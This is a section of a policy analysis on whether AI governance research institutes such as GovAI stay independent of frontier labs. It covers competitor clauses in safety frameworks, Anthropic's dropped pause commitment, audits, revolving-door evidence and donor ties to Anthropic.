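GovAI's 2025 policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* covered several companies with similar provisions. It described marginal risk as a sensible measure in general, for instance when a company compares its model with a world in which the attacker has no AI. It was much more critical of comparisons with competitors' models, and warned that these could erode safety standards even when a company's reasoning about its own model was sound. A single defector might lead many companies to relax their safeguards at once, or standards might slip through a "boiling frog" effect, in which nobody notices a series of small increases in risk. The brief, which GovAI published as its authors' own view without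 formal peer review, concluded that the industry should not accept such comparisons as best practice before much more analysis and public discussion.

OpenAI's conditions partly address this. A public announcement makes a sudden collapse in standards easier to see, and a lab that must stay more protective than the competitor it is responding to cannot lower its safeguards quite as far. A gradual decline is harder to stop. Suppose a lab relaxes its safeguards five times in response to competitors, and each time the risk rises by 5%, which the lab might fairly call too little to matter. The risk would end up about 28% higher, even though the lab could have met OpenAI's conditions at every step.

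*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), one of Anderljung's listed publications, raised the problem ten months before OpenAI adopted its clause. It warned that if companies set their baseline by what they expect of competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. It also advised companies to state increases in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

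OpenAI's promise to confirm that the risks had changed also poses a practical difficulty, because a company has to monitor the outside world to do that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of 12 companies' policies, found that ten of them scored 10% or less on monitoring changes in external risk. No company had documented how it decided how much risk to tolerate. In the broader category of analysing and evaluating risk, the median score was 17%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 28%.

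### The EU Code of Practice

While OpenAI was loosening its own framework, the European Union was writing rules for the same risks. Its AI Act places legal duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice sets out a way to meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code, which the labs would have to decide whether to accept. Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 regulation paper, was one of the vice-chairs, according to GovAI's *Markus Anderljung*.

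The European Commission published the final Code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Anderljung was only one of several people in charge of the drafting, and companies commented on the drafts, so the labs' signatures do not prove that GovAI had persuaded them of anything. The labs also had a practical reason to sign, because the Code gave them a recognised way to comply with the AI Act, which they had to do anyway.

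In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining how its practices matched its new legal obligations under the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. California had passed the act a year after the veto of SB 1047. Neither the Code nor the act is an American federal law, although OpenAI had argued in 2024 that the federal government should take the lead. The document is both the published framework that California requires and the public summary of OpenAI's safety measures under the Code.

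The law California passed centres on a published plan, which makes it closer to Anthropic's July 2024 proposal than to Wiener's original bill. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI can still change those extra practices on its own, and GovAI's objection to competitor clauses is as relevant to them as before.

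### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, dropping its 2023 promise to pause whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for the change is that if a careful lab stops and its rivals carry on, the most capable models will soon come from companies that take less care, and the careful lab will have lost its influence over the industry. Dafoe's academic work on technology and competition supports this argument. But a competitive company could use the same argument to excuse almost anything it wants to do. Anthropic's condition could also excuse it more often than OpenAI's clause would excuse OpenAI, because OpenAI needs a competitor to release a dangerous system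 without comparable safeguards, while Anthropic needs only to be in a close race. If the leading labs stay level, the conditions for a pause may never arise.

The policy's history also weakens the case that ideas from the institutes and their circle constrained the labs. An Anthropic co-founder co-wrote the 2023 paper on model evaluation, which recommended such pauses, but Anthropic openly changed its commitment before any publicly known case in which it had to halt a frontier model to honour it. In the terms of Toner's paper on costly signals, the damage to its reputation was evidently not enough to deter it.

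Van der Merwe and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2024, when they wrote that one company's irresponsible practices might have "a contagion effect" on the others. GovAI's 2025 brief made the same case in more detail. Both warnings apply to version 3.0, though they were written before it.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (June 2026) took a harder line than he had with his GovAI co-authors. Society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models, and he argued that liability is in some ways "actively perverse". He called for giving government bodies or "credibly neutral third-party experts" the power to investigate and reduce the risks. His proposal would also remove a lab's control over the decision to pause.

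Other outside judges remained fairly favourable to Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks and once funded FHI researchers, grades AI companies on areas including their safety frameworks and their plans for existential risk. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic led in five of six areas. A lab can rank first while its standards fall, as long as its competitors' standards are lower.

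### Compliance reviews, audits and embedded evaluators

The labs have moved towards the researchers more on outside scrutiny than on pausing. GovAI's *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (May 2025) made a detailed proposal for an independent party to check whether a company is following its own framework. If a lab has promised to test its models every three months, the reviewer would look for the test records and ask what happened after a bad result. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning such reviews. The third draft of the EU Code recommended that companies assess whether they would keep to their frameworks.

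GovAI's researchers distinguished a compliance review from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework would keep people safe if the company followed it. A lab could pass a compliance review with a weak framework, or after weakening a strong one. A reviewer who found Anthropic in full compliance with version 3.0 would therefore have nothing to report about the lost promise to pause. OpenAI could likewise invoke its competitor clause and remain compliant as long as it met the conditions. This makes compliance reviews easier for labs to accept, but they are still worth having. If Kokotajlo's account of the Indian release is right, a reviewer with access to the records should catch that kind of breach.

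Brundage's AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has the broader aim of universal audits, which would include companies that had never volunteered for one. According to CNAS, Brundage is also a member of the Scientific Panel for the EU AI Act, one of the few laws that could make such audits matter. GovAI's researchers have moved in the same direction. *Frontier AI Auditing*, one of Anderljung's publications, defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, combined with an evaluation, which is considerably more than checking whether a company keeps its own rules.

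In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside specialists who would work within a lab. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other labs, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman had promised OpenAI would match it. Two years earlier, Amodei had worried about the state's control over auditors and OpenAI had opposed a bill requiring audits, so both companies had become somewhat more open to outside evaluation.

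The pledges might help with a concern Shevlane and colleagues raised about models that only a lab's own programmers use. Someone who works in the building might see a good deal of that use, which an auditor arriving just before a release would mostly miss. The arrangement's value depends on questions GovAI's researchers had already listed for compliance reviews, such as who does the work, what information they see, what they can publish and how a bad finding affects the next release. It also depends on how long the pledges last, because a company can choose to withdraw a voluntary promise.

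Embedded evaluators may also lose some of their impartiality, as Brundage thought he had at OpenAI. Payment by an outside body and a fixed term might reduce this problem but would not remove it.

### Which critics had worked at a lab

Former lab employees were most prominent in the disputes over SB 1047 and audits. Kokotajlo and William Saunders argued for the bill after leaving OpenAI, and Leike supported it while working at Anthropic. Brundage, the only one of the four who had held a governance post at FHI, worked on audits. All four wanted other people to be able to see or report what happened inside the labs, the subject on which their experience counted most.

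The case against competitor clauses came mainly from GovAI. The published biographies of Anderljung, the best-known researcher involved, mention no job at a lab. But GovAI was helping companies write safety and security policies while also criticising such policies. In its report for 2025, it said it was receiving more requests for advice from AI companies that were drafting them.

The proposal for embedded evaluators came from Amodei, the head of Anthropic, though he had known some of the institutes' researchers since the 2017 Oxford workshop.

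## Whether staff movement makes governance research less independent

Governance research is independent of the labs if the researchers would have published the same conclusions had no lab been able to hire them, give them information or enrich their donors. Nobody can observe what they would have published in that case, so the evidence consists of incentives, a few studies, and cases where researchers and labs wanted different things.

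### The hope of a lab job

A fellow who hopes to work for Google DeepMind next year has a reason not to annoy it. Without falsifying anything, she could pick a topic the company is comfortable with, or recommend a voluntary standard where she might otherwise have recommended a fine. No one seems to have published a study of this among AI governance researchers, but economists have studied something similar among government officials.

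*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) studied American patent examiners, some of whom later work for firms whose applications they judged. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. These patents received fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker applications through.

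In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, tended to get tougher results if they later joined law firms that defend the companies the commission charges. This is probably because winning hard cases shows future employers how capable a lawyer is. The researchers also found some signs of leniency among lawyers in the Washington office.

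A governance researcher who hopes to work at a lab has a reason to be rigorous in her published work, because the lab can see that she found a real flaw in its policy and may want to hire her for that. She has less reason to be rigorous when she comments privately on a lab's draft policy, since few people will ever know how hard she pushed. If the hope of a job does bias her work, it probably does so mostly in private advice and in the choice of topics.

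The hope of a lab job may also be weak for most fellows. GovAI names more public bodies and think tanks than labs among the places they go, so a fellow who wanted to please her most likely employer might write with a ministry in mind. But even a small chance of a lab job could influence what fellows write.

GovAI could use the alumni database it built in 2025 to test whether staff movement makes its research less independent. Reviewers who did not know the fellows' later careers could rate how much each fellow's proposals would burden the labs. If the fellows who later joined a lab had proposed less burdensome measures than the rest, that would be some evidence of reduced independence, though people who already agreed with the labs might also be more likely to apply to them.

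Auditors face a more acute version of the same problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditing organisations and the companies they audit. It also recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in those companies. A register would suit research institutes well. A cooling-off period would be harder to justify, because it would burden a junior researcher on a three-month fellowship far more than a professional auditor, and it would prevent the placements that Dafoe counted as a success.

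### Co-authors and access to information

Lab employees were a minority of the 2023 paper's authors on regulating frontier AI, but any author of a joint paper can ask the others to soften a sentence, and people who want her name on the paper will often agree. Such requests may explain the cautious choices that made the 2018 and 2020 reports easier for lab staff to sign, although there could have been other reasons. However, two Google DeepMind employees signed the 2023 paper, which discussed licences, even though Google had opposed a new AI agency.

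Readers of these papers could at least see who worked for whom, but other ties are less visible. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), most scientists know they should report payments and shares, but they vary in whether they declare past funding, collaboration or special access to data. The paper recommends fuller disclosure, which would let editors and readers treat independence as one of several strengths a study can have. It does not call for complete separation between companies and universities.

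Special access matters because the labs hold most of the information. Outside evaluators usually work on a lab's models because the lab has invited them or is paying them, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that the company controls the terms in both cases. It cites reports that developers have limited what evaluators can learn about a model and given them very little time. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may worry that the lab won't invite them back.

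Research can also depend on a lab in a milder way, by using its methods. GovAI's 2025 work on how many jobs language models might affect used exposure ratings that researchers had developed at OpenAI, and two of those researchers were co-authors. GovAI reported that the average American company has 17% of its workforce's tasks exposed to language models directly, and 47% if companies partly build the models into their software. There is no sign that OpenAI influenced these figures, and it is not obvious whether the company would prefer high or low ones. But an outsider who wanted to challenge them would have to start with the ratings developed at OpenAI.

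The counterargument is that researchers without access to the labs would know less and make more mistakes. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of researchers in AI safety and ethics, includes both views. Several participants doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research, and one objected to the assumption that the labs know what they are talking about because they employ the best scientists. But the study also stresses the value of the labs' data and researchers, and one participant said that companies doing risky research should behave more like academics.

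Advice is the hardest case. In 2025 GovAI gave frontier companies feedback on their safety frameworks and briefed policymakers who wanted to understand those frameworks. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends restricting the other services that auditors sell to the companies they audit, because people who helped to design something are poor judges of it. This recommendation does not directly apply to GovAI, which does not certify anyone. Still, an official who asks GovAI whether a lab's framework is good may be asking people who commented on the draft.

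### What the labs allow people to publish

OpenAI's restrictions on publishing were among the reasons Brundage gave for leaving. Such restrictions bias the literature even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a lab's staff complete ten studies, five of them favourable to the company, and the company releases those five and only two of the others. Readers see seven studies, 71% of them favourable, when the true share is 50%.

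Outsiders cannot correct for this without knowing how many studies the company held back. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* suggests that companies running experiments on people should need approval from an ethics board, perhaps with advance registration, so that outsiders could estimate how much work goes unpublished. That would help with studies of users, but it would do little for a policy researcher's memo on whether her employer's safety framework is adequate.

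Staff at the institutes do not need a lab's permission to publish, which is the best reply to the worry that staff movement makes their research less independent. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would make the distinction between outside researchers and lab staff less clear, because they would have privileges like those of employees. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, tensions over what the evaluators could publish were already threatening their independence by November.

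### GovAI's donors and Anthropic

GovAI does not take money from the labs. Its *Conflict of Interest* states that it "does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations" and will refuse any donation that might compromise its independence or accuracy. People with strong conflicts must stay out of the relevant decisions and give no opinions on them. The policy on company money could change and covers only donations, but the funders that GovAI named for 2025 include no companies.

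GovAI's funders in 2025 were Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many small donors who gave through two online platforms. According to GovAI's conflict-of-interest page, written before Coefficient Giving changed its name, most of the institute's money up to then had come from that funder. The page also lists the Center for Emerging Risk Research, another grant-maker, among the main funders. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in May 2021, it named several of the people and organisations behind these grants as investors.

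| Funder of GovAI | Main source of its money | Part in Anthropic's first round |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Moskovitz invested |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | Tallinn led the round |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | Its own funds | It invested |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors whom it advises | Not among the named investors |

GovAI has a rule against company donations, but some of its donors still become richer, or have more to give away, if Anthropic prospers, and GovAI's researchers can work that out. There is no public evidence that a donor has asked GovAI to go easy on Anthropic. A grantee might go easy on the company without being asked, particularly if it depends on a few large donors.

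The donors' beliefs seem to have come before their financial interests. Open Philanthropy was funding research at FHI in 2017, four years before Anthropic existed. A donor who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic has a reason both to fund research on governing it and to back a company that promises to be careful. That explains the investments without any bad motive, but a donor who funds the research and has a stake in the company still has a conflict of interest.

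A fair test would be whether GovAI judges Anthropic more leniently than OpenAI for similar conduct. Its brief on competitor clauses came out in 2025, before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. GovAI planned more work in 2026 on how companies should take account of competitors' models, so readers will be able to compare that work with the brief.

Some people worry more about the donors' ideas than about their shares. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an institution that would watch public sources for signs of people losing control of AI systems. It names longtermist foundations as the natural funders but warns that the institution would have to answer to their priorities, risk tolerances and assumptions about when and how AI becomes dangerous. This warning is more credible than most because the proposal needs the money. The paper also notes that most of the donors are in the United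 States, with a smaller group in Britain, so an institute that depends on them may neglect what other countries want from AI governance.

The field is small and well funded. Longview funds GovAI, and in late 2026 the director of Longview's AI programme, who ran its AI grants, was also on GovAI's list of affiliates.

### Seventeen interviews on regulatory capture

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) look at how companies influence policy more generally. They define regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a company has not captured regulators if it persuades officials to adopt a good law or lobbies unsuccessfully for a bad one.

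Wei conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. One was with a current congressional staffer, one with a former staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American non-profits, and four with people at European or British think tanks. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI. Wei showed the interviewees a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

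| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Decide which problems and solutions people discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through money, computing power and contacts | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
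| Media capture | Sponsor coverage and cultivate journalists | 7 |

Academic capture is most relevant to the institutes, since several interviewees thought think tanks were exposed to it too. One congressional interviewee said companies could support people whose sincere beliefs "happen to line up with theirs" without needing to pay anyone to change their mind. Every researcher could then be honest while the field as a whole leaned towards the companies. Another interviewee described standing at a conference with a group of people very critical of corporate influence and finding that a large percentage of them had at some point been affiliated with DeepMind.

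A think-tank executive worried that voluntary promises such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. GovAI advises companies on such policies, so it may be helping to set that agenda. Wei and colleagues add, however, that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

Experts disagreed about the "revolving door", the movement of staff between government and industry. Some did not consider it a major issue yet. Others expected it to grow once AI rules existed, and one thought it might reach the scale seen in the defence industry. Another compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible experts had ties to the industry.

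Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that protect incumbents. Only three mentioned companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

The sample was small and not random, and the table of channels probably prompted some answers. A count of interviews measures how many experts worry about a channel, not how much influence passes through it. The interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047 and before the labs adopted competitor clauses, so some interviewees might answer differently now.

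Wei and Carson Ezell, who co-wrote the capture study, have since published with GovAI staff. Wei co-wrote the 2025 paper on agent infrastructure with Anderljung, Rajkumar and others, and a survey of local American officials with a GovAI researcher. By late 2026 he was a research scholar at GovAI. Ezell co-wrote a paper on analysing incidents involving AI agents with GovAI's Alan Chan. GovAI's report for 2025 doesn't name the study's other two authors, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande. The study thanks Anderljung for feedback or conversations and came out of RAND, which Matheny runs. None of this discredits the findings, which are unflattering to think tanks. But it shows that people who study capture in this field can soon end up working with the institutes such a study might examine.

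### AI safety as a community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues studied the researchers and activists instead of the companies. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They analysed four activities through which members sustain it: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

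They illustrate the result with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the community's forums. By then the same community has influenced her major career decisions and supplied much of what she reads, and its other members advise governments and speak to the press.

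Ahmed and colleagues see a particular moral outlook spreading through industry, universities and policy organisations, whose members keep it in the debate. Dafoe described much the same process in a 2020 essay and considered it the main value of governance research. The two accounts agree on the facts about careers but differ over whether the outlook deserves its influence, which no study of careers can settle.

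Shazeda Ahmed explained her reasons in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). In 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the community, she noticed computer science professors accepting grants that freed them from teaching, without asking what the donor believed. When she presented her work at Princeton, a philosopher asked whether the community disclosed its funding, as researchers paid by the tobacco industry must. Ahmed answered that she had instead seen forum users advising each other not to mention links to effective altruism.

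That is anecdotal, and it does not fit GovAI, which names its main funders. The study also leaves out comparable communities, such as researchers who work on discrimination by existing AI systems, so it cannot show that this one is unusually closed. Its own review process was rather inward-looking too, since the editors of the special issue asked contributors to review each other's papers. They did this because earlier reviewers elsewhere had discouraged criticism of the field.

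Less hostile sources also describe the field as insular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped the burdens of academia by building their own intellectual world, but may have lost some of academia's strengths. GovAI's departure from Oxford illustrates both effects, since it can hire more freely but publishes some work without formal peer review.

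### Two opposite charges

People who distrust the institutes make two opposing accusations. One is that the labs captured the researchers, who lend credibility to rules the labs find acceptable. The other is that a network of effective altruists captured the labs and is now capturing governments.

Gebru (2022), a computer scientist and prominent critic of the large AI companies, made an early version of the second charge in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*. She wrote that effective altruism was driving the field's research agenda and had created a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. The philosopher Émile Torres, her co-author on related work, told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation for the leading AI companies, whose founders were inspired by ideas about superintelligence.

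In October 2023 Politico extended the charge to Washington, reporting that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, later told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist groups spent $10m a year on congressional fellowships, though he gave no source. Politico also supplied evidence for the other charge that year, reporting that technology companies such as Google and Microsoft were funding congressional staff who worked on AI. Wei and colleagues cite that story.

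In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering and blamed it for a wave of state AI laws. In his view, the company uses the AI safety community's fears to get rules that hurt smaller rivals. Gebru and Torres think the founders believe what they say, while Sacks's accusation is more convincing if they don't.

Cases in which a lab's commercial interests conflicted with the researchers' views are the best way to tell whether the labs captured the researchers or the network captured the labs. Under the first explanation, the researchers should have sided with the lab, and under the second, the lab should have accepted the commercial loss.

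Neither happened in the disputes over SB 1047, competitor clauses and Anthropic's promise to pause. Many safety researchers backed the bill that OpenAI and Google opposed, GovAI criticised the kind of competitor clause that OpenAI had adopted, and Anthropic, the lab with the closest ties to effective altruist donors, dropped its promise. These cases count against the strong version of both charges. They are less informative about quiet influence, since a topic that everyone avoids produces no public disagreement.

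Governments have not behaved as though the network controlled them either. Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) noted that a group of senators' AI policy plan made headlines for its emphasis on innovation, but he took its section on guarding against risks as a sign of the safety community's influence. A better test would compare how members' positions on AI changed in congressional offices that had Horizon fellows and in similar offices that did not.

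Sacks's charge against Anthropic needs a different test, based on whether the company asked for rules that would cost its competitors more than itself. Anthropic asked for SB 1047 to be weakened, which does not look like an attempt to shut out rivals. But one of Wei's interviewees suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that others have to pay to catch up. Anthropic already had a safety plan and wanted every frontier developer to publish one. This part of Sacks's charge is plausible, but publishing a plan costs little for any company that can afford to train a frontier model.

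### The case for the traffic

The labs know far more than anyone else about their models, so officials who lack expertise tend to get it from the companies they mean to regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats this dependence as a route to capture, because the dominant companies have their own interests at stake. Former lab staff can reduce the dependence. Jade Leung can tell British ministers from experience which of a lab's claims to believe, and she would not have learned that from a career spent wholly outside the labs. Wei and colleagues accept the point when they discuss the revolving door, warning that limits on movement must still let governments hire technical experts.

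If governance researchers were kept out of the labs, other people would fill the policy jobs. OpenAI's policy leaders increasingly came from government and politics. Without people like Brundage, though, the company might have had a weaker programme of outside red teaming.

The institutes also publish work that the labs would not choose to release. In 2025, GovAI and the OECD surveyed experts and found general agreement that several groups of stakeholders should set the thresholds for dangerous AI, which labs now mostly set for themselves. In a GovAI report that December, Luca Righetti estimated that if AI enabled another 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1%. That would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti and his reviewers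 acknowledge that the estimate is highly uncertain, but it gives a regulator a reason to demand safeguards.

A GovAI report that criticizes the labs should reassure critics who suspect that the labs have captured the institute. Critics who agree with Gebru may see the same report as another advertisement for how powerful the labs' products are, and another distraction from the harm that AI already does. Publishing such criticism therefore does almost nothing to answer their objection.

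Disclosures by former insiders are the strongest evidence in defence of staff movement. They include Kokotajlo's account of an unapproved release in India and Toner's account of what OpenAI's board did not know. Brundage's case complicates the arguments on both sides, because he became a critic after leaving OpenAI but was also sure that working there had biased his analysis at the time. People who have stayed at a lab may have the same bias without having had a reason to say so.

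Selection remains the hardest problem for defenders of the research's independence. In his introduction to GovAI's 2025 report, Garfinkel asked how decision-makers could ensure that valuable AI systems are "developed quickly and adopted widely" and how they could protect the public. Both questions are reasonable, and many governments ask them. But someone who thinks the labs should stop building frontier models is unlikely to want a job at one, and may not apply to GovAI either. Even if GovAI published every criticism its researchers wrote, it could still hear little from such people.
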